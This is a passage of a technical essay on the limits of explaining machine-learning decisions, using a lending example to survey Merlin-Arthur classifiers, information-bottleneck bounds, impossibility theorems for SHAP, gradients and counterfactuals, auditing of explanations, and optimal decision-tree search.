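*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma et al., 2022) illustrates the problem with pictures of boats and islands. Sea and sky appear equally often in both classes, but the selector shows sea for every boat and sky for every island. The classifier can then identify the class from the selector's choice, so high accuracy is not evidence that the selected features are informative.

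Precision measures the quality of a feature. If the selector shows a feature z for some case, the precision of z is the probability that another case containing z belongs to the same class. For example, if the feature "sea" is equally common in both classes, its precision is 50%.

### An adversarial selector

Wäldchen and colleagues' remedy is to add a second selector that tries to mislead the classifier. They call the classifier Arthur, the helpful selector Merlin and the hostile selector Morgana. Arthur receives a feature without knowing which selector sent it, and may answer "Don't know!".

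If Arthur treats every answer about renting as a sign of default, Morgana can send him the answer about renting from an applicant who will repay. Arthur learns to answer "don't know" when given such a feature, so Merlin has to find features that Morgana can't misuse.

Two rates describe the result. Completeness is the probability that Arthur gives the correct class when Merlin chooses the feature. Soundness is the probability that Morgana does not make him give the wrong class. The corresponding failure rates are ε_c and ε_s. Wäldchen and colleagues measure completeness and soundness on test data because they consider modern models too complex for guarantees based on a realistic number of training examples.

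Low failure rates alone don't guarantee high precision. Wäldchen and colleagues give an example with 14 pictures in two classes. In the first class, six pictures each show a different fish, and the seventh shows six kinds of fruit. In the second, six pictures each show a different one of those fruits, and the seventh shows all six fish. Arthur can take any fish as evidence for the first class and any fruit as evidence for the second. This fails only for the two pictures that show six things, which are one-seventh of the total. Yet every fish and fruit appears once in each class, so each has a precision of 50%.

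The difficulty is that features can be spread out in one class and concentrated in a few cases of the other. Wäldchen and colleagues call this asymmetric feature correlation and measure it with a number κ, which is 6 in the example. A simple version of the resulting bound holds if the classes are equally common and Morgana finds a misleading feature whenever one exists:

average precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − κ·ε_s.

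To see why, let F be the set of features that Arthur accepts as evidence of default. Morgana can fool him about any repaying applicant who has a feature in F, so such applicants must be rare. But each of them might have many features in F, which would make an individual feature more common among repayers than the failure rate suggests. By definition, κ limits this effect on average. Adding the cases in which Merlin fails gives the bound. Wäldchen and colleagues prove a theorem that includes κ and also allows all three players to be imperfect. Its guarantee depends on how strong Morgana is relative to Merlin.

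They assume that every case has exactly one correct class, which isn't true of loans. The lender could still use the method to explain its black box by treating the black box's decisions as the classes. Suppose ε_c is 2% and ε_s is 1%. If κ is 1, the average precision is at least 97%. The lender may not know κ, but it can't be larger than the number of features that Merlin could choose for one applicant. If Merlin reveals one of 20 answers, κ is at most 20 and the guarantee drops to 78%. If he reveals three, he has 1,140 possible choices and the bound becomes vacuous, although the true κ may be much smaller.

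Precision also sets a minimum for mutual information, the number of bits by which the selected feature reduces uncertainty about the class. With two equally common classes, the maximum is one bit. An average precision of 97% then guarantees at least 0.81 bits, while 78% guarantees only 0.24.

Another of their theorems avoids κ by leaving out some cases. If Arthur's best strategy fails for a share ε of cases against the strongest Morgana, then removing at most that share leaves a population in which every feature Merlin selects has perfect precision. In the fish and fruit example, this means removing the two crowded pictures. The guarantee doesn't extend to the original population, where a fish is still uninformative.

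All these guarantees depend on a capable Morgana, because a weak one makes Arthur look sounder than he is. The lender can avoid this problem by having a computer try all 20 answers, or all 1,140 combinations of three. An image has far too many possible regions to try them all. Wäldchen and colleagues tested their bounds on handwritten digits, using either numerical optimisers or neural networks as the two selectors. They chose small datasets, on which they could verify high mutual information directly. They also showed that the game prevents a manipulation that had worked against other explanation methods.

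High precision shows that the selected features are good evidence for the class, but not why Merlin chose them over other good evidence or how Arthur weighs them, since both can be neural networks.

### Compression and generalisation

Mutual information also appears in a well-known theory of why networks generalise. According to the information bottleneck principle, a network should turn its input X into an internal representation Z that discards as much information about X as possible while keeping what predicts the outcome Y. *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle* (2015) called compression necessary for generalisation.

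In 2019 Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues conjectured a bound on the generalisation gap,

√( (2^I(X;Z) + ln(2/δ)) / 2n ),

where I(X;Z) is the mutual information between the input and the representation. Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, explain that this fails when the encoder, the part of the network that computes Z, learns from the same data. The lookup table from the lender's first example shows the problem. Let Z be the recorded outcome for any set of answers on file and a random guess otherwise. Z is a single yes or no, so it contains at most one bit about the applicant. With 10,000 files, the conjecture would then limit the gap to 1.7 percentage points, but the real gap is close to 50.

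Compression isn't necessary for good generalisation either, as Kawaguchi and colleagues acknowledge. A network could copy all 20 answers into Z and then base its predictions only on whether the applicant missed a payment. Those predictions would generalise like those of a tree with one question, even though Z keeps every answer.

Kawaguchi and colleagues prove two valid bounds. If the encoder is fixed without using the training data, the gap is at most on the order of

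√( (I(X;Z|Y) + 1) / n ),

where I(X;Z|Y) counts only the information about the input that the outcome doesn't already reveal. This covers a lender that takes an encoder trained elsewhere and fits only the final step. If the encoder also learns from the lender's files, the bound becomes

√( (I(X;Z|Y) + I(φ;S) + 1) / n ),

where φ is the encoder and I(φ;S) is the information that it contains about the training sample S. Both expressions leave out constants and logarithmic factors. If the outcomes are as unpredictable as coin tosses, the lookup table stores at least 10,000 bits about its 10,000 files. The second expression is then at least 1, and correctly gives no guarantee. The additional term works like the description lengths in Occam bounds.

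Both theorems assume finitely many possible inputs, as on a digital computer, because I(X;Z) can be infinite for continuous data. In 2023 experiments, Kawaguchi and colleagues found that the generalisation gap often correlated with the amount of unnecessary information in a network's hidden layers.

### How strict is the bound for SMILE?

*SMILE* (Yang, Schmatz and colleagues, 2026) combines feature selection with an information bottleneck for medical diagnosis. For breast cancer, the system selects 30 measurements from each of three kinds of molecular data, encodes them and predicts the tumour's subtype. Training rewards accurate predictions and penalises the information that the selected features X̃ retain about the full data X. Yang and colleagues state that the generalisation gap "roughly obeys"

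√( (Σ I(X̃;X) + 1) / N ),

where the sum is over the kinds of data, N is the number of patients, and constants and logarithmic factors are again missing. They conclude that SMILE has no intrinsic trade-off between explainability and accuracy.

The proof doesn't establish this bound. It starts from Kawaguchi and colleagues' theorem for a fixed encoder but omits the condition that the encoder be independent of the training data. SMILE trains its selectors and encoders on the same patients, so the bound needs the additional term I(φ;S). The later steps, which replace the information in the combined representation with a sum over the kinds of data, are sound.

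The training penalty doesn't directly control the quantity in the bound either. SMILE measures the information its encoders retain, which can't be more than I(X̃;X) and may be much less. The two are equal if the encoders lose nothing, but Yang and colleagues themselves call that assumption over-optimistic.

Even a valid bound of this form might be vacuous for the breast cancer data, which cover 875 patients. If each of the 90 selected measurements contributed ten bits to the sum, the expression would be slightly above 1 even without the missing constants. A small generalisation gap also wouldn't rule out a loss of accuracy, because discarding information can raise the training error.

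The experimental evidence on accuracy is better. On COVID-19 data, SMILE was 92.4% accurate at predicting which patients would have severe symptoms, compared with 83.3% for the best competitor. In the fairest test, Yang and colleagues added feature selection to two existing models, using scans from 100 people with or without glaucoma. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, rose from 65.4% to 69.2% for one model and from 70.1% to 72.4% for the other. Selecting features did not make these models less accurate, although the sample was small.

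It is less certain that the selected features explain the diagnosis, because SMILE trains its selectors and classifier together without an adversary. When Yang and colleagues replaced the learned selections for breast cancer with random ones, accuracy fell from 87.3% to 70.7%. The choice of features therefore matters, but encoding would produce the same drop, since a random choice can't carry a coded diagnosis. The information bottleneck doesn't discourage encoding either, because its ideal representation contains only the diagnosis, which a selector could provide by encoding it.

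## When explanations of complex models say nothing

A lender that already has a black box can't build the explanation into its training. It usually explains decisions one applicant at a time, with a list of feature scores or a sentence such as "you would have been approved with an income of $45,000". In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) prove that several popular kinds of explanation reveal nothing about the black box beyond the decision itself, in a precise sense, if the black box could be any function from a very flexible class. This holds even when the lender is honest and computes every explanation exactly.

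### Ruling out possible models

Suppose an outsider knows that the black box f belongs to a class F, such as all decision trees of depth three, and learns its output for an applicant x₀. The functions that f could still be are

F_predict = { g in F : g(x₀) = f(x₀) }.

The lender then gives its explanation, which leaves

F_explain = { g in F_predict : the same explanation is valid for g at x₀ }.

Günther and colleagues call the explanation informative if

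Rad(F_explain) < Rad(F_predict),

where Rad is the Rademacher complexity on m randomly drawn applicants. An informative explanation therefore leaves a set of functions that is worse at matching random signs.

An explanation that the lender invents without looking at f fails this test, because it rules out no function. "The model refused you because its output was 'default'" is perfectly faithful, but it also fails, because the applicant already knew the decision.

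An explanation that rules out only a few functions can also be uninformative. If f is a tree, its output is constant between cut-offs, so its gradient is zero for almost every applicant. A gradient of zero at an income of $50,000 rules out trees with a cut-off at exactly $50,000. But moving such a cut-off slightly leaves the tree's predictions for the m sampled applicants unchanged, so the complexity stays the same. Gradients are uninformative here even though every tree in the class is short enough to read.

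### A straight line and a wiggly line

Let x be an applicant's income in thousands of dollars above the average, and suppose the black box predicts the lender's profit in dollars as

f(x) = 300 + 20x.

The outsider knows only that f is a straight line with a slope between −50 and 50. Once they learn that f predicts $300 for an applicant with average income, they can rule out every line that doesn't pass through that point. If other applicants' incomes differ from the average by a mean of $10,000, the Rademacher complexity of the remaining lines on one sampled applicant is 50 × 10 = 500. Learning that the gradient is 20 then rules out all but one line and lowers the complexity to 0, so the explanation is as informative as it could be.

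Now suppose the black box adds a tiny, rapid wiggle:

f(x) = 300 + 20x + ½ sin(200x).

Its predictions never differ from the straight line by more than 50 cents, but its gradient is 120 at the average income and −80 at an income about $16 higher. If the outsider knows only that f is differentiable and stays within $1 of some straight line, they can learn nothing about its predictions at other incomes from the gradient at one income.

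The proof starts with any function g in F_predict, such as the one that best matches the random signs, and changes it only near x₀. With probability 1, none of the sampled applicants is exactly at x₀, so some small interval around x₀ contains none of them. The proof replaces g with f in the middle of this interval, keeps g outside it, and joins the two smoothly. The new function has f's gradient at x₀, so it belongs to F_explain. It also has g's output for every sampled applicant, so it matches the signs as well as g does. The explanation therefore hasn't lowered the complexity.

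The same argument works for the class of all differentiable functions with outputs between −1 and 1, with any number of features. It still works if the slopes are bounded, because a small enough change to f doesn't need a steep slope. It fails if the curvature is also bounded, because the gradient at x₀ then restricts the values f can take near x₀.

However, the outsider could learn the overall slope of the wiggly line from two ordinary predictions. Each prediction is within $1 of the underlying straight line, so if the two incomes are $10,000 apart, the estimated slope is off by at most $0.20 per $1,000 of income. The gradient fails because it measures the function on too small a scale.

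### Four kinds of explanation

Günther and colleagues extend the analysis from gradients to three other common explanations.

SHAP gives each feature a share of the difference between the applicant's prediction and the average prediction. It reveals the applicant's features one at a time, fills in the rest with values from other applicants, and records how much each newly revealed feature changes the average output. A feature's share is the average of its changes over all possible orders of revealing the features.

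Suppose the black box outputs the default rate of each group in the lender's earlier table. It outputs 60% for a renter who missed a payment and 14.4% on average. Fixing only the missed payment raises the average to 55.2%, while fixing only renting raises it to 17.3%. The missed payment therefore adds 40.8 points if revealed first and 42.7 if revealed second, so its share is 41.7. The share for renting is 3.9, and the two shares add up to 45.6, which is 60 minus 14.4.

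An anchor is an if-then rule that the applicant satisfies, such as "if income is above $50,000 and debt is below $10,000, the model predicts repayment". Its coverage is the share of all applicants who satisfy the rule, and its precision is the share of those applicants who get the same decision as this one. An anchor is called perfect if its precision is 100%.

A counterfactual is a changed version of the application that would get the other decision. Any such version is a weak counterfactual, while a strong counterfactual is the nearest one, which guarantees that no smaller change would alter the decision. Practical methods search for a nearby version without proving that it is the nearest, so they produce weak counterfactuals.

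The table gives the main results for features recorded as exact amounts.

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for | Addition that helps with flexible classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions; polynomials of any degree | Functions with limited slopes and curvature | A certified stable neighbourhood |
| SHAP | Trees of unlimited depth | Trees of limited depth | None given |
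| Anchor with precision below 100% | Trees of unlimited depth | Trees of limited depth | Raising the precision to 100% |
| Weak counterfactual | Trees of unlimited depth; all continuous functions | Trees of limited depth | Proof that it is the nearest |

The positive results for trees hold only if m, the number of sampled applicants, is large enough.

### Why SHAP fails on deep trees

The SHAP result is more surprising than the gradient result because SHAP averages the black box's output over many applicants. Changing f only near x₀ would therefore not be enough to produce the required SHAP values.

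But SHAP uses less of the data than it seems to. Suppose the black box uses exact income and exact debt, so that each applicant is a point on a chart with those two axes. To explain one applicant's prediction, SHAP uses that prediction, the average prediction over all applicants, and the average predictions along two lines, one for people with exactly the same income and one for people with exactly the same debt. If income and debt vary continuously, the probability that another sampled applicant lies on either line is zero.

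A deep enough tree can therefore have the same SHAP values as f and still match any random signs. It copies f on the two lines and gives the required output in a tiny box around each sampled applicant, where no box touches the lines. It then adjusts its output slightly in some other region to restore the overall average. The Rademacher complexity stays at 1, its maximum.

SHAP also fails for sums of one curve per feature if each curve can be a tree of unlimited depth. It fails even though it gives each curve's exact value at x₀, minus the curve's average. With unlimited depth, the income curve can jump anywhere, so its value at $50,000 doesn't constrain its value at $50,001.

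These arguments don't cover coarsely recorded data. If the lender rounds incomes to the nearest thousand dollars, many applicants share each income, and the lines become strips that have positive probability. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is informative when f is constant on each cell of a known grid and every cell can contain applicants. The lender's 20 yes/no features form a grid with 1,048,576 cells, so the theorem requires a sample of at least 1,048,575 applicants.

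The proofs that SHAP is informative on grids and shallow trees use only the sum of the SHAP values. This sum reveals the black box's average output, which restricts how f can behave elsewhere. The lender could publish that average instead, so these results don't show that dividing the prediction among the features gives an outsider any information.

Knowing the grid isn't enough if some cells are always empty. Suppose the two features are again stated income and tax-record income, which always agree. SHAP combines one person's stated income with another's tax record, so it depends on the black box's output in the empty cells, which represent applications that nobody submits. Günther and colleagues show that SHAP is then uninformative for functions with an average output of zero, because a function can take any values in those cells. A dishonest lender could therefore choose how SHAP divides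 the prediction between the two incomes without changing a single real decision.

### Explanations that cover a region

An explanation can be informative for a flexible class if it guarantees something about a whole region of applicants. Suppose the lender reports the gradient at x₀ and also certifies that, within a distance r, gradients at any two points x and y satisfy

|∇f(x) − ∇f(y)| ≤ δ·|x − y|.

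Within that distance, predicting f from its value and gradient at x₀ gives an error of at most (δ/2)·|x − x₀|². In the profit example, if the gradient is 20, r is 10 and δ is 0.5, someone who earns $10,000 more than the applicant must have a predicted profit $175 to $225 higher. The wiggly black box couldn't get this certificate, because its gradient changes by 200 over $16 of income.

Günther and colleagues prove that gradients with such a certificate are informative even if the outsider knows only that f is differentiable with limited slopes. Perfect anchors and strong counterfactuals are informative for the same reason, since both guarantee that the decision stays the same throughout a region. This holds even for trees of unlimited depth, so the title of the paper's first version claims too much. The negative results apply to explanations without such a guarantee.

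Günther and colleagues also state that a set of explanations can't be informative if each one is uninformative by itself. This is true of gradients, because one can alter a function near several points at once, but not of anchors. Suppose the rule "income above $50,000" covers 50% of applicants with a precision of 90%, and the rule "income above $40,000" covers 62.5% with a precision of 92%. Both rules predict repayment, and the exceptions to each make up 5% of all applicants. Everyone who satisfies the first rule also satisfies the second, so the exceptions are the same people. Neither rule is informative by itself for trees of unlimited depth, but together they imply that the black box predicts repayment for everyone who earns between $40,000 and $50,000, which is a perfect anchor.

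### What feature scores reveal about changing a feature

A refused applicant may read a negative score for income as a sign that earning more would help, or a score of zero as a sign that income doesn't matter. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that such conclusions can be no better than guesses. Their theorem covers every method with two properties:

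- Completeness: the scores add up to the difference between the applicant's prediction and the average prediction for a comparison group, called the baseline.
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score that its own function would get alone.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline case to the applicant, then multiplies that average by the difference between the two.

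For example, if a black box uses only income, completeness forces income's score to equal the applicant's prediction minus the average prediction. Suppose two such black boxes make the same predictions for everyone who earns between $45,000 and $55,000. In that range the predicted credit score rises with income, and it is 60 at $50,000. If the average prediction is 50 for the first black box and 70 for the second, then for an applicant who earns $50,000, income's score is +10 under the first and −10 under the second. Yet a small raise would increase that applicant's predicted credit score equally under both. A third black box could have predictions that fall with income near $50,000 and still give income a score of +10.

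The theorem makes this general. Choose any two ways in which the output might respond to one feature near x₀, such as rising and falling, and any test that decides between them from the scores. Its specificity is the lowest probability that it correctly accepts "rising" for any rising model, and its sensitivity is the lowest probability that it correctly accepts "falling" for any falling model. Then

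specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A coin toss achieves 50% for both, and no test based on the scores can improve on this trade-off.

The theorem requires the feature to vary continuously and the baseline to include values outside the neighbourhood of x₀. The class of models must also contain functions that behave as chosen near x₀ and consist of any two joined linear pieces elsewhere. Moderately large networks built from standard piecewise linear units meet this last condition, but linear models don't, and most scores are correct for them.

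Bilodeau and colleagues point to a study of clinical trials in which researchers inferred from near-zero Shapley values (the quantities that SHAP computes) that some eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' relative risk of death. The theorem shows that this inference isn't valid in general.

They also claim that gradients can perfectly detect whether a model is sensitive to small changes in a feature, if the changes are small enough. This is false as stated, because the size of the changes is fixed before the model is chosen, and a model can be flat at x₀ but jump a little further away. Günther and colleagues alter models in this way. If the model's curvature is at most β and the sensitivity threshold is ε, the claim is correct for changes smaller than ε/(2β).

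The problem isn't confined to contrived models. For models of the form axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution, Bilodeau and colleagues state that the score at x = 1 has the opposite sign to the slope at least a quarter of the time. This requires a condition they don't state, such as the baseline having an average of zero. If n = 2 and the baseline has an average x of zero and an average x² of 0.6, the signs differ 30% of the time. If the baseline is instead the single point 0.9, still with n = 2, they differ less than 1% of the time.

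In experiments from 2022, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard data sets and tried to infer from attribution scores which features mattered and in which direction. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than random guessing. Gradients and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

One proposed remedy is to define the question precisely and then run the model many times. If an applicant wants to know whether a higher income would help, the lender can change the income and look at the new prediction. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for individual features can fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and suggests scoring groups of features instead.

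### No explanation fits every neighbourhood

The average-case bounds for local surrogates assume a fixed choice of neighbourhood. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, prove that a surrogate chosen for one neighbourhood can always fail in another. They call this a no-free-lunch theorem. Let G be the class of simple functions, let ℓ measure the error of a surrogate at one point, and let

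d(f, G) = min over g in G of max over x of ℓ(f, g, x).

Let d(f, G) be the smallest worst-case error that any simple function in G can achieve in approximating the black box f. Even if a surrogate from G fits f well in one neighbourhood of x₀, there is another neighbourhood of x₀ in which its largest error is at least d(f, G).

The proof uses the definition of d(f, G), by which every surrogate has an error of at least d(f, G) somewhere. The new neighbourhood is the straight line from x₀ to the point where the chosen surrogate's error is largest.

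For example, let f(x) = x² for x between −1 and 1. The linear function with the smallest worst-case error is the constant ½, and that error is ½. The local surrogate g(x) = 0 at x₀ = 0 has an error of at most 0.01 for x between −0.1 and 0.1, but its error at x = 1 is 1.

The theorem needs no assumptions about the kind of model or data, but its conclusion is weak. The new neighbourhood may extend far from the applicant, to applications that nobody would submit. The limit also applies to the largest error rather than the average error, which is only one-third on the line from 0 to 1 in the example. If f is in G, d(f, G) is zero and the limit is trivial. A lender can largely avoid the problem by stating which applicants each explanation covers.

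### Auditing explanations from outside

Outsiders may not trust the lender's explanations, even if each one states its region. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies how much data outsiders would need to check them. In the paper, an explanation consists of a region R_x around the applicant x and a simple classifier g_x that should agree with the black box throughout that region. Anchors fit this description directly, and LIME and gradients fit it approximately. SHAP doesn't fit because it specifies neither a region nor a classifier.

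The local loss is the share of applicants in the region for whom the explanation is wrong:

L(x) = P[ g_x(x′) ≠ f(x′) given that x′ is in R_x ].

The auditor picks a threshold γ and wants to estimate the share of explanations with a local loss of at least γ. It receives randomly drawn applicants, the black box's decision on each, and the explanations.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the auditor needs more data as the regions get smaller. They measure the size of the regions by the locality Λ, the probability that a random applicant falls into the smallest region. They also prove an upper bound, which shows that auditing is possible when the regions are reasonably large.

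To see where the difficulty comes from, suppose every region covers one in a million applicants, like the earlier neighbourhoods that spanned half the range of each of twenty features. One lender's explanations are each wrong about 10% of the other people in their regions. A second lender's explanations are perfect 90% of the time, and the remaining 10% are wrong about everyone in their regions except the applicant being explained. With γ at 20%, the correct answer is 0% for the first lender and 10% for the second.

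With 10,000 files, about 100 explanations have another applicant in their region to check against. Each check fails with probability 10% for both lenders, so the auditor needs explanations with at least two checks to tell the lenders apart, and it can expect fewer than one of those. Explanations with five checks start to appear at around 200,000 files, and most explanations have several checks only with several million. In general, the auditor needs on the order of 1/Λ files to check a typical explanation, so each additional feature in this example doubles the number of files needed.

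The auditor could still use the 100 checks to roughly estimate the average local loss. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg rejected the average because a few terrible explanations can produce the same value as many mediocre ones. Using a threshold instead makes the audit more meaningful but much harder.

Auditing is also difficult because the auditor has to accept whichever applicants turn up. If it could submit realistic applications it chose from one explanation's region, 185 would be enough to estimate that explanation's local loss to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence, however small the region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users and the organisations that coordinate them can't audit explanations by pooling what they receive, and that an official auditor would need more access to the model. They accept that an explanation can have a low local loss and still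 mislead, so even a successful audit would not be enough for trust.

### How far the negative results reach

Under these theorems, whether an explanation is informative depends entirely on what the outsider already knows. If the outsider knows that the black box is a tree of depth at most 20, a weak counterfactual is informative even though such a tree can have a million leaves, because the counterfactual uses up one of them. The proof requires a sample of at least 1,048,575 applicants. If the outsider knows no limit on depth, the same counterfactual for the same black box is uninformative.

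An informative explanation may therefore reveal almost nothing. For trees of unlimited depth with outputs between −1 and 1, a perfect anchor that covers a share q of applicants lowers the Rademacher complexity from 1 to

1 − q/2.

An anchor that covers 1% of applicants lowers it to 0.995, and one that covers one in a million lowers it to 0.9999995. Both count as informative. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that their definition doesn't measure how much an explanation reveals, and leave that to future work.

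The definition can also be too strict. Rademacher complexity depends on the best-matching function in a class, however implausible that function is. Suppose an outsider is 99% sure that the black box is linear but can't rule out any other differentiable function. The class then contains all differentiable functions, so the gradient counts as uninformative, even though the outsider can be 99% sure of predicting the black box correctly for everyone.

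Knowledge of how networks are trained could help in the same way. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce a function with a special bump at exactly one applicant's income. Günther and colleagues cite research showing that accurate image classifiers can have low curvature, the condition that makes gradients informative. Bilodeau and colleagues experimented on ordinary trained networks and found that, on simple tabular data, gradients often worked where SHAP and Integrated Gradients did not. This suggests that training helps some methods more than others.

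A person can learn what to do from an explanation without learning much about the black box. If the lender tells a refused applicant that an income of $45,000 would have been enough, with everything else unchanged, the applicant knows how to get a loan from the same black box. Under the definition, this weak counterfactual is still uninformative for a flexible class, because other applicants almost never have exactly the same details. The applicant also has reason for caution, since nothing guarantees approval at $45,100.

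Günther and colleagues anticipate the objection that an explanation need only concern one decision. They reply that explanation methods examine the black box's behaviour at other points, so explanations should reveal something about it. They add that nobody can formally judge an explanation on its own, without considering others. This is a good reason to doubt that auditors can learn about a model from such explanations, but it doesn't show that the explanations are useless to the people who receive them.

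### The right to an explanation

Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that current local explanation methods could be appropriate under the Act, or for auditing and high-risk uses in general, unless the developer also states that the model is simple or the explanation is locally stable. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) had already given technical, legal and philosophical arguments against relying on such methods when the provider and recipient of an explanation have conflicting interests.

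The theorems support part of this position. If the law is meant to let outsiders work out how a model treats people in general, an isolated gradient or list of SHAP values may not be enough. But the theorems don't determine what the law requires. A court might decide that an applicant is entitled only to know what would have changed the decision, and a correct counterfactual provides that.

The auditing result matters more directly for enforcement, because a right to an explanation does little good if the lender can make one up. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg argue that legally required explanations must be verifiable, and suggest giving a third-party auditor access to the model's full specification or even its training data.

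Outsiders would also need to check the extra statements that Günther and colleagues ask for. A lender could claim that its model's gradients are stable within $10,000 of every applicant's income, but an outsider who sees only decisions and explanations couldn't confirm this. If the model is a tree of depth three, the lender could publish the tree instead.

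## The computing cost of readable models and exact explanations

Even if a readable rule predicts well and the lender has enough files to identify it, finding it can take too long. Explaining an existing model can be just as slow if the explanation must be both short and exactly right. Complexity theory studies how computing time grows with the size of a problem. A problem is tractable if some algorithm can solve it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of its size, and intractable if every algorithm's time must grow faster, for example by doubling with every extra feature.

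### A short formula that is hard to find

Suppose an applicant defaults exactly when

(missed a payment AND rents) OR (new job AND no savings) OR (high debt).

Dziugaite and colleagues use formulas of this kind, an OR of three ANDs, to show that their constraint on learning can increase computing time as well as reduce accuracy. Each of the lender's 20 features can appear in an AND as a "yes" or a "no", or be absent, so there are 3²⁰ possible ANDs and at most 3⁶⁰ formulas. The natural logarithm of 3⁶⁰ is about 66. The earlier bound for rules with a perfect record then implies that about 6,900 files are enough for the lender to be 95% confident that any such formula that fits them all has a risk below 1%.

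The lender has 10,000 files but no efficient way to find the formula. Dziugaite and colleagues cite proofs from 1988 and 1994 that, unless RP = NP, no algorithm can always output a good OR of three ANDs in time polynomial in the number of features. NP is the class of yes/no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed proof of "yes". RP is the class that a randomised algorithm can solve quickly with only a small chance of missing a "yes". Most computer scientists believe the two classes differ.

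The same rule is easy to learn in another form. It is equivalent to

(missed a payment OR new job OR high debt) AND (missed a payment OR no savings OR high debt) AND (rents OR new job OR high debt) AND (rents OR no savings OR high debt).

Each bracket contains one condition from each of the three original ANDs. If one of those ANDs is true, all its conditions are true, so every bracket contains a true condition and is therefore true. If all three ANDs are false, each has a false condition, and the bracket made of those three conditions is false.

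With 20 features, there are 9,920 brackets of up to three conditions. The lender can start with all of them and cross out every bracket that is false for at least one person who defaulted. This takes at most about 100 million checks, which a computer can do in seconds. The procedure never crosses out a bracket that belongs to the true rule, so the AND of the remaining brackets fits every file.

That AND may contain thousands of brackets, so nobody could read it. It also needs more data because there are 2⁹⁹²⁰ possible ANDs of brackets, which raises the number of files the same bound requires from 6,900 to about 688,000. With the lender's 10,000 files, the bound guarantees a risk of at most 0.7% for the short formula and 69% for the long one. For n features, the number of files required grows in proportion to n for the short form and n³ for the long form.

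The lender can't avoid this problem by learning the long AND and then shortening it. If an efficient algorithm could always turn the long AND into an OR of three ANDs with nearly the same predictions, the lender could use it to find the short formula efficiently, which the theorem rules out. Extracting a readable surrogate from an accurate model can therefore be intractable even when a perfect surrogate exists.

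### Optimal decision trees

Hyafil and Rivest proved in 1976 that finding the best small decision tree is NP-hard. CART avoids the problem by building trees greedily. Van der Linden, van den Bos and Demirović (2026), in *Search Strategies for Optimal Classification and Regression Trees*, point out that greedy trees can in theory be arbitrarily larger than the best tree, and that in experiments they have also been larger and less accurate. *Anytime Optimal Decision Tree Learning with Continuous Features* (2026) reports that when depth is fixed, greedy trees are less accurate on new cases than optimal trees of the same size.

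For shallow trees, an exact search can be much faster than checking every tree. There are 1.28 billion ways to choose the seven questions of a depth-three tree on 20 features. But once the lender has chosen the top question, the best subtree for applicants who answer "yes" doesn't depend on the best subtree for those who answer "no", so the search can find the two separately and split each of them again in the same way. It then tries only 20 · 2 · 20 · 2 · 20 = 32,000 questions at the bottom level. This method is dynamic programming, and for any fixed depth its running time is polynomial in the number of features.

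But the exponent grows with the depth. The FICO credit data have 758 yes/no features after researchers convert exact amounts into cut-offs. The same calculation gives 1.7 billion bottom-level questions at depth three and 2.6 trillion at depth four. Solvers prune most of this search, but every extra level makes it much harder.

In *Scaling Optimal Classification Trees via Adaptive Feature and Sample Reduction*, Tu and Fan (2026) timed current solvers on five data sets with between 10,459 and 786,363 rows and between 230 and 758 yes/no features, giving each run 600 seconds on a desktop computer. STreeD is an exact solver based on dynamic programming. Adaptive STreeD, their own method, considers only 20 promising features at a time. It merges rows that are identical on those features, solves the smaller problem with STreeD, and repeats this with new candidate features. The table shows median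 run times.

| Depth | STreeD | Adaptive STreeD |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 s | 5 s |
| 3 | 98 s | 13 s |
| 4 | 607 s (time limit) | 18 s |
| 5 | No tree | 42 s |
| 6 | No tree | 95 s |
| 7 | No tree | 224 s |

DL8.5, another exact solver, always returned a tree at depths five to seven but never proved one optimal. Adaptive STreeD can prove only that its tree is the best for the 20 features it is considering. Even so, at depths two to four its training accuracy was within 0.1 percentage points of STreeD's in 60 of 75 comparisons.

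Van der Linden and colleagues compared 18 search strategies on numerical data, where every observed value is a possible cut-off. At depth three, their solver was 110 times faster than Quant-BnB, an exact method from 2022. At larger depths, every strategy exceeded the 15-minute limit on almost every data set. *A Moving-Horizon Approximate Branch-and-Reduce Method for Deep Classification Trees* (2026) reports a similar pattern on 51 small data sets, where DL8.5's run time rose steeply between depths four and eight.

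These results support Rudin's claim that solvers find good sparse trees within minutes, as long as the trees are shallow. Shallow trees may be enough for many lenders. In Tu and Fan's tests, accuracy on new data was highest at depth three for two data sets, at depth four for two more and at depth five for the FICO data. Deeper trees fitted the training data better but predicted new data less accurately.

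A lender doesn't need to prove that its tree is optimal to use the finite-class generalisation bound, because the bound covers every tree of a given depth, however the lender found it. The proof is useful when the best tree found still makes many mistakes. It shows that no tree of that depth fits the files better, so the lender knows it needs a different class of models rather than a better search.

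### Answers that settle a decision

The lender can explain the model's decision by naming answers that were enough to determine it. A set of features S is a sufficient explanation if keeping the applicant's answers on S fixed keeps the model's prediction the same, whatever the other answers are. A sufficient explanation is like a perfect anchor, except that it must hold for every possible application, including those that nobody would submit.

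Suppose the lender's tree first tests whether the applicant missed a payment and, if so, whether the applicant rents. If both are true, it predicts default. For everyone else, it tests whether the applicant has a new job and predicts default only if they do. For an applicant who missed a payment, rents and has a new job, the tree predicts default after two tests.

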